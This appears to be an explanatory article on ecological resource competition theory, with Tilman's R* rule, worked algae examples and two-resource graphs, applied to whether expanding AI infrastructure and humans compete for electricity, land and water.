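# Resource competition theory and whether humans and AI need the same limiting resources

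## What a limiting resource is and why the question arises for AI

In ecology, resource competition theory explains how populations affect one another by using up the same scarce resources. Ecologists developed it largely for algae and plants, which compete for light and for nutrients such as nitrogen, phosphate and silicate. Its best-known result is that when populations compete for a single nutrient, the one that can maintain its numbers at the lowest level of that nutrient eventually displaces the others.

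A few writers have recently applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), whose data centres use electricity, land and water that people also use. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, cites the ecological rule that two species cannot stably share one niche, but declines to say whether AI and humans share one. The rule holds only under certain conditions, so the answer depends on whether humans and AI meet them.

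### Two algae in one flask

The ecologist David Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, defined a resource as something that a population consumes and that, over some range, makes the population grow faster when there is more of it. Most of the later theory uses this definition. Warmth makes many algae grow faster, but it is not a resource because algae do not use it up. Consumption here includes occupying space, which Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, count as a resource that an individual ties up while it lives and frees when it dies. A resource is *limiting* when its scarcity holds growth down. People cannot live without oxygen, yet oxygen does not limit the human population, because more of it would not lead to more people.

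Diatoms, single-celled algae that build their shells from silicate, are a simple example. In a laboratory flask, water containing silicate drips in at a steady rate, while the same volume overflows and carries some cells away. A species persists only if its cells divide at least as fast as the overflow removes them. If one species, B, is alone in the flask, it multiplies while silicate is plentiful. But more cells take up more silicate, so the silicate level drops and division slows. The population stops growing once silicate has fallen to the level at which division matches loss. Ecologists call that level R* (pronounced "R star").

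Suppose B's R* is 5 units and we add a few cells of species A, whose R* is 2. At 5 units of silicate, A divides faster than it washes out, so its population grows and the silicate level falls below 5. B then loses more cells than it gains. A keeps lowering the silicate level towards 2 units, and B gradually disappears. Ecologists call this outcome competitive exclusion.

The species with the lower R* wins, even if it grows more slowly when silicate is abundant or starts with fewer cells. R* rises with the rate of loss and changes with the environment. In the experiments reported in *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient*, the diatom *Asterionella formosa* displaced *Synedra ulna* below 20°C when the two competed for silicate, and the reverse happened above 20°C, as predicted from how each species grew on silicate.

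A harms B only by taking up silicate, which is exploitation competition. In interference competition, organisms harm their rivals directly. *Patchiness and Co-Existence of Indigenous and Invasive Mussels at Small Spatial Scales* gives territoriality, overgrowth and chemical attack as examples. *Physical evidence of direct antagonistic interactions between trematodes in the host gut* documents another case, in which parasitic flatworms attack their own kind inside a host's intestine and leave blisters on the victims. Tilman's equations leave out interference, because in them a species' growth depends on resource levels and never directly on how many rivals are nearby. The theory therefore covers only the harm that one population does to another by using up resources, and not war between humans and machines, sabotage or seizure by force.

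### From Volterra to Tilman

Armstrong and McGehee trace the mathematics of exclusion to the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra, who in 1928 was apparently the first to use a model to suggest that species limited by one resource cannot coexist indefinitely. The Russian biologist Georgii Gause tested the idea with protozoa and published the results in 1934. By the 1960s ecologists disagreed about whether the "competitive exclusion principle" was a principle at all. Lawrence Slobodkin called it a tautology. G. Evelyn Hutchinson more or less agreed, and thought it was useful for that reason. If exclusion follows logically from certain assumptions, then wherever competitors coexist, an ecologist can look for the assumption that fails. In the case of humans and AI, few would dispute that exclusion follows from Volterra's assumptions, and the argument is about whether those assumptions hold.

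The standard equations of competition gave each species a number for how strongly it depressed the other's growth, but didn't explain why it had that effect. Tilman's example is Gause himself, who had to rely on intuition to predict how inhibitory substances would affect competition between two yeasts. Ecologists addressed this by adding the resource to the equations, so that populations affect each other only through what they consume. Robert MacArthur published such a model in 1972, but warned that models built to fit each species would lose the generality of the older approach. Several others followed during the 1970s, and some ecologists borrowed the microeconomic theory of how consumers choose among goods.

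Tilman turned this work into predictions that an experimenter could check. In *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, Tilman (1999) recalls that he moved from physics to ecology partly because of Hutchinson's puzzle about why most lakes hold many times more species of algae than there are nutrients in short supply. His doctoral work led to a theory of resource competition and to experiments, published in 1976 and 1977, that he describes as the first in which theory predicted how species would interact. He defines R* as the level to which a species growing alone reduces its limiting resource. An experimenter can therefore measure R* for each species separately and predict which will win before growing them together.

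Tilman presented the theory as building on earlier work. His 1980 article lists MacArthur and half a dozen other modellers, and presents its condition for coexistence on two resources as a generalization of one that León and Tumpson published in 1975. *Resource Competition and Community Structure* (Tilman 1982) then extended the approach to whole plant communities, mostly with graphs. MacArthur's older model is still in use. Sakarchi and Germain (2025), in *The American Naturalist*, argue that it keeps much of the biology and is simple enough to work with.

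### What exclusion would require

The question arises partly because AI uses some of the same resources as living things. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) describes data centres as competing with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with people and other animals for water and energy. Its example is the cornfields of Virginia giving way to "datafields". In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) think AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year, which would shorten the time it takes demand to double from about 23 years to about 5.

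One population can exclude another through resource use only if the same resource limits both, the first can subsist on less of it, and nothing else stops the first from drawing the resource down below the level the second needs, so overlapping resource use and fast growth are not enough for exclusion.

One resource can limit both populations in the sense the theory requires even if people are not short of it today. A population with plenty of silicate, or plenty of electricity, is still in danger if a rival can keep using the supply until little remains. The relevant resource is the one that would hold human numbers down at the level the rival leaves behind. The idea is still awkward to apply to people, because human numbers do not follow supplies the way algal numbers follow silicate. Many of the countries with the lowest birth rates are rich and well fed. *Scaling the human niche* (2025)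 adds that the human niche has been expanding and diversifying for hundreds of thousands of years, which makes it unclear where its limits lie. An ecologist can measure the R* of a diatom in a few weeks, but nobody has a comparable figure for humanity, and technology would keep changing it.

In ecology, many things can stop a winning species before it displaces its competitors. It may run short of another resource, or conditions may change. In a simulation of Tilman's, many species persisted on one limiting resource because the temperature kept fluctuating and each species did best at a different temperature. For AI, the possible obstacles would also include laws, property rights, and the machines' need for human labour.

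### What counts as an AI population

AI has no unit as obvious to count as the cells in a population of algae. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models humans and AI as two interacting populations and defines an AI individual as a fixed quantum of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. The size of the AI population therefore measures computing capacity, not the number of models in service. One AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment, which takes roughly three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. An instance brings in revenue and attention, which can support further instances in the next cycle.

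Hintze takes reproduction more literally and asks how a language model could make another language model. The easiest way is to copy the file that holds its learned parameters, which takes no more work than copying any other file. Training a new model on the old one's output takes billions of words of text and days of processor time, even for one of the smallest models. But a copied file does nothing until somebody supplies a processor and electricity to run it, and a million idle copies would use almost nothing that people want.

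For a question about resources, the AI population has to include the equipment that consumes them. Lo and Zhao treat energy and hardware supply as part of the population's environment, which suits their interest in how selection acts on AI behaviour. This suits resource competition less well, because most of the copper, land and fuel would go to mines, power plants and chip factories. A more useful definition includes both the running AI systems and the chips, data centres, power plants and factories that sustain them. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since a power station may serve both a town and a data centre, in which case only part of it belongs to the population, but some such boundary is necessary.

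On this definition, an AI population reproduces when it adds capacity in the form of chips, software to run on them, buildings to house them, and power plants to supply them. It loses capacity when chips fail or become obsolete, power plants wear out, or operators switch systems off. Its R* for electricity, for example, would be the lowest availability of electricity at which new capacity still keeps pace with those losses.

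People currently do much of this reproducing, since they dig the ore, run the factories and approve the budgets. This dependence does not seem to stop AI from counting as a population in the biological sense, though one could object that a population must be able to sustain itself. Hintze answers a similar objection by pointing out that no known organism builds itself unaided. Viruses use the whole machinery of their hosts, and humans need amino acids that their bodies cannot make. The dependence does matter a great deal for whether AI could exclude humans completely, because an AI population that still needed human workers would be destroying its own means of reproduction.

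### Compute as a manufactured input

Nobody needs compute to stay alive, and for almost all of history people had none. This might suggest that compute limits AI, food and shelter limit people, and two populations with different limiting resources cannot exclude one another.

The problem with this argument is that compute is manufactured. Companies make it from chips, electricity, buildings and cooling, which in turn require ore, fuel, land and water. Whether AI and people need the same limiting resource therefore depends on what limits compute. If the bottleneck is a specialised chip factory, AI can take the factory's whole output and people lose little that they need to live. If the bottleneck is electricity or land, people are competing with AI even if they have no use for processors, as when a farmer loses the lease on a field to a data centre.

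### Three different outcomes

Discussions of AI and resources often conflate three outcomes: people having less each, a smaller population, and extinction. The flask example shows how they differ. Suppose B's R* is again 5 units and silicate falls from 20 units to 10. Each cell gets less and divides more slowly, but the population keeps growing. It shrinks only when silicate drops below 5 units, and it disappears only if silicate stays below that level.

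For people, poverty, population decline and extinction are less closely linked. More expensive electricity can leave households poorer for decades while the population grows, and a population can also shrink while its members get richer. Extinction can also come long after decline begins. A population of 8 billion that shrank by 1% a year would halve in about 69 years but take around 2,270 years to fall to one person. In Volterra's equations, the losing species approaches zero but never reaches it. Armstrong and McGehee report an objection by the ecologist LaMont Cole that every real population is finite and so will eventually die out through chance fluctuations. Exclusion in a model is therefore a steady tendency towards zero, and predicting how long it takes requires knowing the rates. Exclusion is also local, since *Synedra* can disappear from a flask at one temperature and thrive in a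 flask at another, whereas human extinction would mean that people disappeared everywhere.

Each outcome therefore needs its own evidence. A higher electricity bill near a data centre shows that some people have less, but is very weak evidence about extinction.

Mathematical theory can establish what follows when the conditions for competitive exclusion hold. Laboratory and field experiments show how often real organisms behave as the theory predicts, and the record of wild species shows what happened to other animals as people took over their land and food. The evidence on humans and AI consists of estimates of the physical resources each needs, market data from 2025 and 2026, formal economic and evolutionary models, and calculations of waste heat. Claims about AI systems far more advanced than today's rest mostly on arguments.

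## Theory of competition for one resource

Ecologists can predict which population will win a competition for one resource by measuring how fast each grows when the resource is plentiful, how sharply its growth drops as the resource runs short, and how quickly it loses members. The prediction comes from two equations, one for population size and one for resource level.

### The equations

Let N be the number of individuals and R the level of the resource. The population changes at the rate

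dN/dt = N × [rR/(K + R) − m]

Here rR/(K + R) is the growth rate per individual, and m is the loss rate, which in a flask is the fraction of cells that wash out each day. The constant r is the maximum growth rate, with unlimited resource, and K is the resource level that gives half that rate. As R increases, growth rises steeply at first and then levels off, because a cell can take up silicate only so fast, however much surrounds it. This is the Monod curve, named after the French biologist Jacques Monod. Tilman noted in 1980 that the experiments up to then fitted it or a few similar curves.

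The resource changes at the rate

dR/dt = a(S − R) − qN × rR/(K + R)

S is the level the resource would reach if nothing consumed it, a is how quickly it returns towards that level, and q is the amount used to make one new individual. When several species compete, each has its own population equation, and the single equation for R subtracts the consumption of every species.

A population holds steady when growth equals loss, so that rR/(K + R) = m. Multiplying both sides by K + R gives rR = mK + mR, and collecting the terms in R gives

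R* = Km/(r − m)

The formula works only if r is greater than m. Otherwise the population shrinks however much resource there is.

S, a and q do not appear in R*. Tilman lists four things needed to predict competition in general: supply rates, death rates, consumption rates and growth responses. With only one resource, death rates and growth responses determine the winner, and the other two only affect how numerous it becomes. A species that puts ten times as much silicate into each cell ends up with a tenth as many cells, but its R* is the same. By the same reasoning, a data centre's huge consumption of electricity does not in itself make AI the stronger competitor.

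Speed alone doesn't give a competitor an advantage either. If r and m both become ten times larger, R* stays the same because the factors of ten cancel. The short AI generations in Lo and Zhao's model therefore suggest that competition could proceed quickly, but they don't indicate which side would win.

### Why the lowest R* wins

In another example with two imaginary algae, species A has r = 1.0 per day and K = 10 units of silicate, while species B has r = 0.6 per day and K = 2 units. Both lose a quarter of their cells per day, so m = 0.25. A's R* is 10 × 0.25/0.75, or 3.33 units, and B's is 2 × 0.25/0.35, or 1.43 units, so this time B has the lower requirement.

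Suppose A is alone in the flask and has brought the silicate down to 3.33 units. If we add a few cells of B, they grow at 0.375 a day and lose 0.25, so they double about every five and a half days. Once B has brought the silicate down to 1.43, A grows at only 0.125 a day, half of what it needs to replace its losses, and its numbers halve every five and a half days.

If B is established in the flask first, a few added cells of A cannot multiply, because the silicate is already down to 1.43. B therefore wins whichever species arrives first.

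Armstrong and McGehee proved the rule for any number of species and any growth curve that rises with the resource, provided the resource is non-living and conditions are constant. Their proof does not need Volterra's assumption that growth rises in a straight line. When the resource is below the lowest R*, every population declines and the resource recovers. Once it passes the lowest R*, the species with that requirement increases while the others keep declining. After that, the resource cannot rise high enough for long enough to sustain them.

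Extra supply increases the winner's population but doesn't change the level of resource it leaves behind. In a flask, the silicate in the water and the silicate inside the cells eventually add up to S, so B's final population is (S − R*)/q. If S is 20 units and each cell takes 1 unit, B settles at 18.6. Doubling S to 40 raises the silicate level for a while, and A may recover briefly. But B multiplies until it has used up the extra silicate, and settles at 38.6 with the silicate back at 1.43. Under this model, if AI had the lower requirement for electricity and could keep expanding, new power stations would help people only temporarily.

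### Growth in plenty and persistence in scarcity

A grows faster than B whenever silicate is above 10 units. If a few cells of each start in water with 100 units, A grows at 0.91 a day and B at 0.59. After ten days of plentiful silicate, A outnumbers B by about 25 to 1, and someone who stopped watching then would call A the better competitor. Once the cells have used up most of the silicate, the ratio of B to A rises by about 14% a day, and B matches A in number roughly 25 days later.

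The ranking also depends on the loss rate, as the following values of R* show.

| Loss rate per day | R* of A | R* of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.40 | B |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 1.43 | B |
| 0.40 | 6.67 | 4.00 | B |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 10.00 | neither |
| 0.55 | 12.22 | 22.00 | A |
| 0.60 | 15.00 | none | A |

At a loss rate of 0.5, A and B have equal requirements, and at higher loss rates A wins. B's requirement rises steeply as the loss rate approaches B's maximum growth rate of 0.6. It more than doubles when the loss rate goes from 0.50 to 0.55. Above 0.6, B cannot survive even without competition from A.

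Competitors can also have different loss rates. If B still loses 0.25 a day but A's losses fall below 0.125, A wins, although neither species has become better at using silicate. Higher upkeep has the opposite effect, because a cell that uses part of its intake just to stay alive has less left for growth and needs more silicate to break even. For AI, the equivalent of upkeep would be the electricity that equipment uses just to stay in service, and the equivalent of the loss rate would be the rate at which chips fail or go out of date. Cheaper, longer-lasting hardware could lower AI's R* even if the AI systems became no more capable.

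Growing fast when resources are plentiful and persisting when they are scarce are therefore different abilities, and algae that are good at one often seem to be worse at the other. Edwards, Klausmeier and Litchman (2013), in *A Three-Way Trade-Off Maintains Functional Diversity under Variable Resource Supply*, compared species of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, and found evidence of a trade-off among maximum growth rate, the ability to compete for phosphorus at equilibrium, and the ability to store phosphorus. Storage matters because a cell with reserves can keep dividing after the phosphorus around it has run out.

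The equations don't require a trade-off, though. A species with A's growth rate and B's K would have an R* of 0.67 at a loss rate of 0.25, and would outcompete both at any loss rate where it could survive. The trade-offs in algae come from their biology, and engineers designing machines may face different ones.

### Resource levels that never settle

The population with the lowest R* wins in the long run, once the resource has fallen to a steady level. Some resources, such as a deposit of oil, never reach a steady level because they have no useful resupply. The amount left can only fall, and populations that depend on it alone must eventually decline. Land and recyclable metals fit the equations better, because they become available again when their users die or wear out.

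Living resources can fluctuate without any outside disturbance, because prey reproduce and their numbers respond to the predators that eat them. Armstrong and McGehee simulated two predators that ate the same prey. Predator 1 needed 100 prey to maintain its population and predator 2 needed 110, so the R* rule predicts that predator 1 wins. But predator 1 could eat only so fast when prey were abundant, and its population and the prey's repeatedly boomed and crashed. Prey averaged more than 110 over a cycle, so predator 2, which could take full advantage of the booms, could invade. When predator 2 was common, it steadied the prey at around 110, which was enough for predator 1 to increase again, and both survived indefinitely.

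If a species' growth levels off as a resource increases, the extra growth when the resource is plentiful doesn't make up for the growth lost when it is scarce, so the species needs a higher average level when the resource fluctuates. Suppose the two algae have silicate only on alternate days. To offset losses of 0.25 a day, each must grow at 0.5 on the days with silicate. Both need 10 units on those days, an average of 5, so B loses its advantage. If silicate is present only one day in three, each must grow at 0.75 on that day. B cannot survive on any amount because its maximum growth rate is 0.6, but A can survive with 30 units on that day.

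It is uncertain how often this lets competitors coexist in nature. Abrams and Holt (2002), in *The Impact of Consumer–Resource Cycles on the Coexistence of Competing Consumers*, calculated the range of requirements that would let the other predator coexist with the cycling one. They expressed the width of this range as a percentage of the number of prey the habitat could support without predators. The range was up to 43% wide when the cycling predator reached half its maximum feeding rate at a tenth of that number of prey, but never wider than about 0.6% when it did so at 80%. Abrams and Holt thought ecologists had underrated the mechanism, and cited an estimate that about 30% of nearly 700 long-term records of animal populations show cycles. They also acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated such coexistence in a real system during the previous two decades.

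Fluctuations protect a competitor with a higher R* only if it does better than its rival when the resource is abundant. If both species lose members at the same rate, the one that grows more slowly at every resource level is outcompeted whether or not conditions change. Fluctuations may not protect people, because human populations have rarely grown by more than about 4% a year, and machines that could double their numbers in a year or two would probably gain more from a sudden abundance. Large fluctuations are also dangerous because a small population may not survive the low point. In a three-species model that Armstrong and McGehee discuss, each species repeatedly comes close to extinction and then recovers, but a real, finite population might not recover.

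Armstrong and McGehee show that populations competing for one non-living resource in constant conditions cannot generate cycles of this kind. The system must settle, and exclusion follows. Electricity and metals are closer to this case than fish or timber, although weather, wars and investment booms can still make their supply fluctuate.

### Refuges and uneven supplies

Every cell in a stirred flask is exposed to the same level of silicate, but in a lake or a landscape a resource can be scarce in one place and abundant in another. Ryabov and Blasius (2011), in *Competition on spatial resource gradients*, found that such variation makes coexistence more likely. In one form, a fast-growing species that needs a lot of the resource persists alongside a slow-growing one that needs little, without the two separating into different areas.

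A refuge protects the weaker competitor more directly. If B cannot reach part of a pond, nothing there draws the silicate below A's R* of 3.33, and A can survive. The refuge must supply enough to sustain a lasting population, and the stronger competitor must stay excluded. Land legally reserved for homes and farms could be such a refuge for people, even if machines outside it could survive on far less, but only if the law were enforced.

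A single resource can also vary in quality. Armstrong and McGehee cite a model by Haigh and Maynard Smith in which two predators live on one prey species because they eat it at different stages of its life. The prey species then works more like two resources, and the weaker competitor survives if it competes better for one of them.

### First access and interference

Macmillan's textbook chapter *Competition can occur through exploitation or direct interference* describes competitors that defend a resource without immediately consuming it. A territory holder with a high R* can keep out a rival with a lower R*, because the excluded rival cannot draw the resource down.

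When plants compete for light, leaves at the top of the canopy take it first and shade the leaves below, which take almost none from them. Ecologists describe this by giving each plant a share of the resource proportional to its size raised to a power. If two plants compete and one is twice as big as the other, the bigger plant gets two-thirds of the resource when the power is 1 and four-fifths when it is 2. Competition for soil nutrients seems closer to a power of 1, which is also what R* theory assumes.

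When the power is higher, a small lead in height brings more light, which brings more height, so fast early growth can matter more than the ability to survive on little. In moist soil, where plants compete mainly for light, a crop with a head start can shade out its weeds. In dry soil, most of the competition is underground and weeds are harder to suppress. The plant ecologist Philip Grime's theory, developed in the 1970s, accordingly ties competitive ability to rapid growth and large size, while Tilman's ties it to low resource requirements. An early lead in height may not be permanent, since a seedling that tolerates deep shade can outlast the tree above it and take its place.

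First access and interference favor whichever competitor already holds the resource, even if it is the weaker one. People currently own the land, mines and power stations, and a machine's lower R* does not matter as long as they can refuse to hand these over. If they sell, or if the owners of AI systems acquire most of the supply, the same property rights could shut people out while plenty of the resource remained. When the resource is traded, prices rather than resource levels determine who gets it.

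### Predators that control the winner

HilleRisLambers and Dieckmann note in *Competition and Predation in Simple Food Webs* that ecological theory has linked competition with exclusion, and predation with coexistence. A predator can prevent the weaker competitor's exclusion by adding to the stronger one's losses. Suppose a grazer eats B but not A. If grazing raises B's total losses from 0.25 to 0.375 a day, B's R* rises from 1.43 to 3.33, the same as A's. With slightly heavier grazing, A can increase.

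A and B can then coexist in a stable balance. A holds the silicate at 3.33, and B persists as long as its losses average 0.375. The grazers multiply when B is common and starve when it is rare, so B's losses rise and fall with its numbers. A law that restricted data centres more tightly as they multiplied would have a similar effect on AI, but a fixed tax would not, because it would not change with AI's numbers.

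Holt (1977) argued in *Predation, Apparent Competition, and the Structure of Prey Communities* that two prey species should reduce each other's numbers if they share a predator whose numbers depend on food. More of one prey feeds more predators, which then eat more of the other. He called this apparent competition because the prey can seem to be competing even when they share no resource. In two of his examples, biologists first thought direct competition had separated species into different habitats, but later attributed the separation to shared predators. A species that reproduces too slowly to replace its losses could disappear this way even with plenty of food.

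### Traits that change during the contest

The equations treat r, K and m as fixed, but populations evolve and machines are redesigned. When A is losing to B at 1.43 units of silicate, it could survive by lowering its K from 10 to below 4.3, or by cutting its loss rate m by more than half. A population of a million cells would have about 110 days to make either change before only one cell was left. A could also switch to a resource that B does not use.

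B can also evolve in the meantime. A mutant of B that needs only 1.2 units would displace its parent strain, just as B displaces A, and would leave even less silicate for A. Scarcity therefore favours ever lower requirements. The winner's larger population produces more mutants, while the loser's shrinking population produces fewer, so useful changes are more likely to arise in the winner. Evolution can rescue a weaker competitor that adapts quickly, but one that adapts slowly falls further behind.

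Humans evolve too slowly to benefit in a contest lasting decades, and their need for food and water has a biological minimum, but engineers can redesign a chip within a few years to use less electricity. People can still change much of what they consume through technology and habit. A household that insulates its walls needs less heating, and a country that eats less meat can feed itself from less land.

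## Theory of competition for two or more resources

Most populations need more than one resource. Diatoms need phosphate as well as silicate, and a data centre needs chips, electricity and water. When two resources are limiting, the outcome depends on how much of each the environment supplies and the competitors consume, as well as on loss rates and growth responses. Two species can therefore coexist in one lake while one displaces the other in another lake.

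### Essential and substitutable resources

The outcome of competition depends partly on whether the resources can replace one another. Tilman calls two resources essential if a population needs both to grow, and substitutable if it can live on either alone. Nitrogen and phosphorus are essential for plants, because no amount of one makes up for a lack of the other. Nitrate and ammonium both supply nitrogen, so they may be substitutable for a plant that can use either. For a carnivore, most prey are probably substitutable.

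When two resources are both essential, the one scarcest relative to need sets the growth rate, and adding more of the other has no effect. An experiment by the biologist Michael Droop gives this rule some support. He grew a marine alga that was short of both vitamin B12 and phosphate, and the results fitted the rule better than his own proposal that the two shortages would compound each other. When two resources are perfectly substitutable, growth depends on a weighted total of the two, so enough of one can always make up for a loss of the other.

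Many pairs of resources lie in between. People who eat certain beans together with rice get about 40% more usable protein than if they ate the same amounts separately, because each food contains amino acids that the other lacks. An animal that eats seeds can need fewer of them if it also eats sugary fruit, but it cannot live on the fruit alone if the fruit contains too little protein.

Consumers can also differ in how the same two resources combine to support their growth. Tilman describes a case in which the resources are perfect substitutes for one species, while another species grows best on a mixture. The first species can then win where either resource is much more abundant than the other, while the second wins where the two are more balanced. People and machines may well differ in this way.

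### Tilman's graph

Tilman's method plots the level of one resource, X, on the horizontal axis and the level of the other, Y, on the vertical axis. For each population, an ecologist draws a line through all the combinations of X and Y at which growth balances losses. This zero-growth line, which ecologists call the zero-net-growth isocline, is the two-resource equivalent of R*. The population grows at points beyond the line and shrinks at points between the line and the origin.

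If the resources are essential, the zero-growth line is L-shaped, with its corner at the minimum amount of each that the population needs. If they are perfect substitutes, the line is straight and slopes down from one axis to the other.

The supply point marks the levels the two resources would reach if nothing consumed them. A rich lake has a supply point far from the origin, and a lake with plenty of silicate but little phosphate has one close to the silicate axis. Consumption lowers the levels, and resupply raises them again. Tilman assumes that both resources return at the same relative rate, so resupply always moves the levels straight towards the supply point.

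How far each level falls depends on the consumption vector, an arrow that shows the proportions in which a population uses up the two resources. To find where a population living alone settles, we start at the supply point and follow the consumption vector until we reach the zero-growth line. There, consumption equals resupply and births equal deaths. If the supply point lies inside the line, the population cannot survive even without competitors.

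When one population's line lies entirely inside another's, the inner population can subsist on less of both resources, and it wins wherever either can live. The lines cross only if each population tolerates a shortage of a different resource better than the other does, and then the outcome also depends on the supply point and the consumption vectors.

### Conditions for coexistence

Suppose two populations compete for two essential resources, X and Y. Population 1 needs at least 2 units of X and 6 of Y, written (2, 6), and population 2 needs at least (5, 2). Population 1 uses 2 units of Y for every unit of X, so its consumption vector is (1, 2). Population 2 uses 2 units of X for every unit of Y, so its vector is (2, 1).

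The zero-growth lines cross at (5, 6), the only levels at which both populations hold steady. Population 1 has more X than it needs there, so Y limits it. Population 2 has more Y than it needs, so X limits it.

| Supply point | Levels left by population 1 alone | Levels left by population 2 alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 16) | (10, 6) | (5, 11) | both persist |
| (15, 9) | (13.5, 6) | (5, 4) | only population 2 |
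| (7, 26) | (2, 16) | (5, 25) | only population 1 |

With a supply of (15, 16), population 1 alone uses 5 units of X and 10 of Y, then stops growing because Y has dropped to 6. It leaves (10, 6), more than population 2 needs. Population 2 alone leaves (5, 11), enough for population 1 to grow. Each can therefore increase when it is rare and the other is common, and together they reduce the resources to (5, 6).

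The balance is stable because each population uses relatively more of the resource that limits it. If population 1 becomes too numerous, it mostly depletes Y, which slows its own growth more than its competitor's. Tilman showed that species can coexist stably on any two resources only if each species, compared with its competitor, consumes proportionately more of the resource that more limits its own growth. His proof also assumes that the amounts each individual consumes change only slightly when resource levels do. He thought a looser assumption might be enough, but couldn't find one.

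Coexistence also requires a suitable supply. If we draw a line outward from (5, 6) along each consumption vector, the populations coexist only when the supply point falls between the two lines. For a supply of Sx units of X and Sy of Y, both above the levels at the crossing, this means

1/2 < (Sy − 6)/(Sx − 5) < 2

The ratio is 1 for a supply of (15, 16), 0.3 for (15, 9) and 10 for (7, 26).

When the supply is (7, 26), Y is so abundant that X limits both populations. Population 1 wins because it needs 2 units of X while population 2 needs 5, as the rule for a single resource predicts.

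At (15, 9), population 2 on its own stops growing when X falls to 5, and by then it has also reduced Y to 4. That is more Y than it needs, but population 1 needs 6, so population 1 dies out for lack of Y even though X is what limits population 2. Tilman marks such cases separately on his graphs. They show that competitors don't have to be limited by the same resource when there are two resources, as they do when there is only one. An AI population limited by a shortage of chips could use so much electricity or water that people ran short, even if it had enough of both itself.

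Ecologists can measure all these quantities in real species. At a loss rate of 0.25 per day, the zero-growth lines of the diatoms *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana* cross at 0.2 micromoles of phosphate and 1.9 micromoles of silicate per litre. *Asterionella* can live on less phosphate and *Cyclotella* on less silicate. *Asterionella* takes up about 87 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate, while *Cyclotella* takes up about 6. The theory therefore predicts that they coexist if the supply in excess of the crossing levels contains between about 6 and 87 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate.

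### Swapped consumption vectors

Now suppose populations 1 and 2 keep their requirements but exchange consumption vectors. Population 1 then uses 2 units of X for each unit of Y, and population 2 uses 2 units of Y for each unit of X. Each uses relatively more of the resource that limits its competitor.

| Supply point | Levels left by population 1 alone | Levels left by population 2 alone | Outcome |
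|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 16) | (2, 9.5) | (8, 2) | whichever is established first |
| (15, 9) | (9, 6) | (11.5, 2) | only population 2 |
| (7, 26) | (2, 23.5) | (5, 22) | only population 1 |

With a supply of (15, 16), population 1 alone brings X down to 2, which is too little for population 2. Population 2 alone brings Y down to 2, which is too little for population 1, so neither can invade once the other is established. They could in principle hold steady together at (5, 6), but any small change in their numbers would grow until one disappeared. At the other two supply points the winner is the same as before, because the swap matters only when the supply point lies between the two lines.

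With two resources, but not with one, an early arrival can therefore keep its position by consuming resources, without defending territory or attacking anyone. Tilman noted that taking up more of a resource than growth requires, which he called hoarding or luxury consumption, can exclude a competitor from habitats where the two could otherwise coexist. People might benefit from such an effect at first because they are already established, but a competitor that stockpiled what people lacked could exclude them in the same way.

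### A competitor with its own food supply

Suppose animal A eats seeds and insects, while animal B eats only seeds. If seeds and insects are substitutable, the insects can make A a greater threat to B, even though they give A something else to live on.

Let R1 be the level of seeds and R2 the level of insects. The seeds fall from trees and the insects blow in on the wind, so neither reproduces in the habitat, and both have the same turnover rate. The two animals' net growth rates per day are

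A: 0.1(R1 + R2) − 0.5

B: 0.2R1 − 0.5

This example and its numbers are made up for illustration. If seeds are the only resource, A needs a level of 5 and B needs 2.5, so B wins.

Now suppose the supply levels are 10 for seeds and 20 for insects. Each animal of A removes the same fraction of the seeds as of the insects per day, so a population of A lowers both by the same factor. It stops growing when the two levels add up to 5, which is one-sixth of the total supply of 30. Seeds therefore settle at one-sixth of 10, or 1.67, and insects at 3.33. B cannot survive because it needs a seed level of 2.5, and at 1.67 its numbers halve about every four days.

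A displaces B even if B arrives first. An established B population holds seeds at 2.5 but leaves insects at 20, so a few newly arrived A grow at a net rate of 1.75 a day.

If S1 is the supply level of seeds and S2 that of insects, A alone leaves seeds at

R1 = 5S1/(S1 + S2)

This is below 2.5 whenever S2 is greater than S1, so A excludes B whenever the exclusive supply exceeds the shared one. The table below gives the results for a seed supply of 10.

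| Insect supply | Seeds left by A alone | Outcome | B's numbers, compared with living alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | only B | 100% |
| 2 | 4.17 | only B | 100% |
| 5 | 3.33 | both persist | 67% |
| 8 | 2.78 | both persist | 27% |
| 20 | 1.67 | only A | 0% |

A cannot survive alongside B if the supply of insects is small. A moderate supply lets them coexist, though B becomes rarer, and a large supply eliminates B.

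A brings seeds down to 1.67, a third of the level it would need if it ate nothing else. It can do this because the insects sustain its population while seeds become scarce. A's requirement when living on the shared resource alone is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it can do.

Even a very poor competitor for seeds can win in this way. Suppose A is only half as good at collecting seeds, so that it grows at 0.1(0.5R1 + R2) − 0.5 and each animal removes seeds at half the rate. To live on seeds alone, it would need a seed level of 10, which is the entire supply. It would still exclude B if the supply of insects exceeded 26.25.

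León and Tumpson analysed models of this type in 1975. Ballyk (1989), in *Exploitative Competition in the Chemostat for Two Perfectly Substitutable Resources*, restates their result that the competitors coexist if, at equilibrium, each has a higher removal rate for the resource that contributes more to its own growth. A and B satisfy this condition because A both uses relatively more insects than B does and gains relatively more from them, so any equilibrium between them is stable. Their zero-growth lines cross where seeds and insects are both at 2.5. At that point A consumes equal amounts of seeds and insects, while B consumes only seeds, so they can reach this equilibrium only if the supply of seeds exceeds the supply of insects and both exceed 2.5.

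### The link with apparent competition

The same effect underlies apparent competition, in which two prey species reduce each other's numbers by feeding a shared predator. In Holt's basic model, the population of a food-limited predator stabilizes only when a weighted total of its prey reaches a fixed value, so more of one prey means less of another. In the example, A's food must add up to 5, so a larger supply of insects leaves fewer seeds, which harms B because it depends on them.

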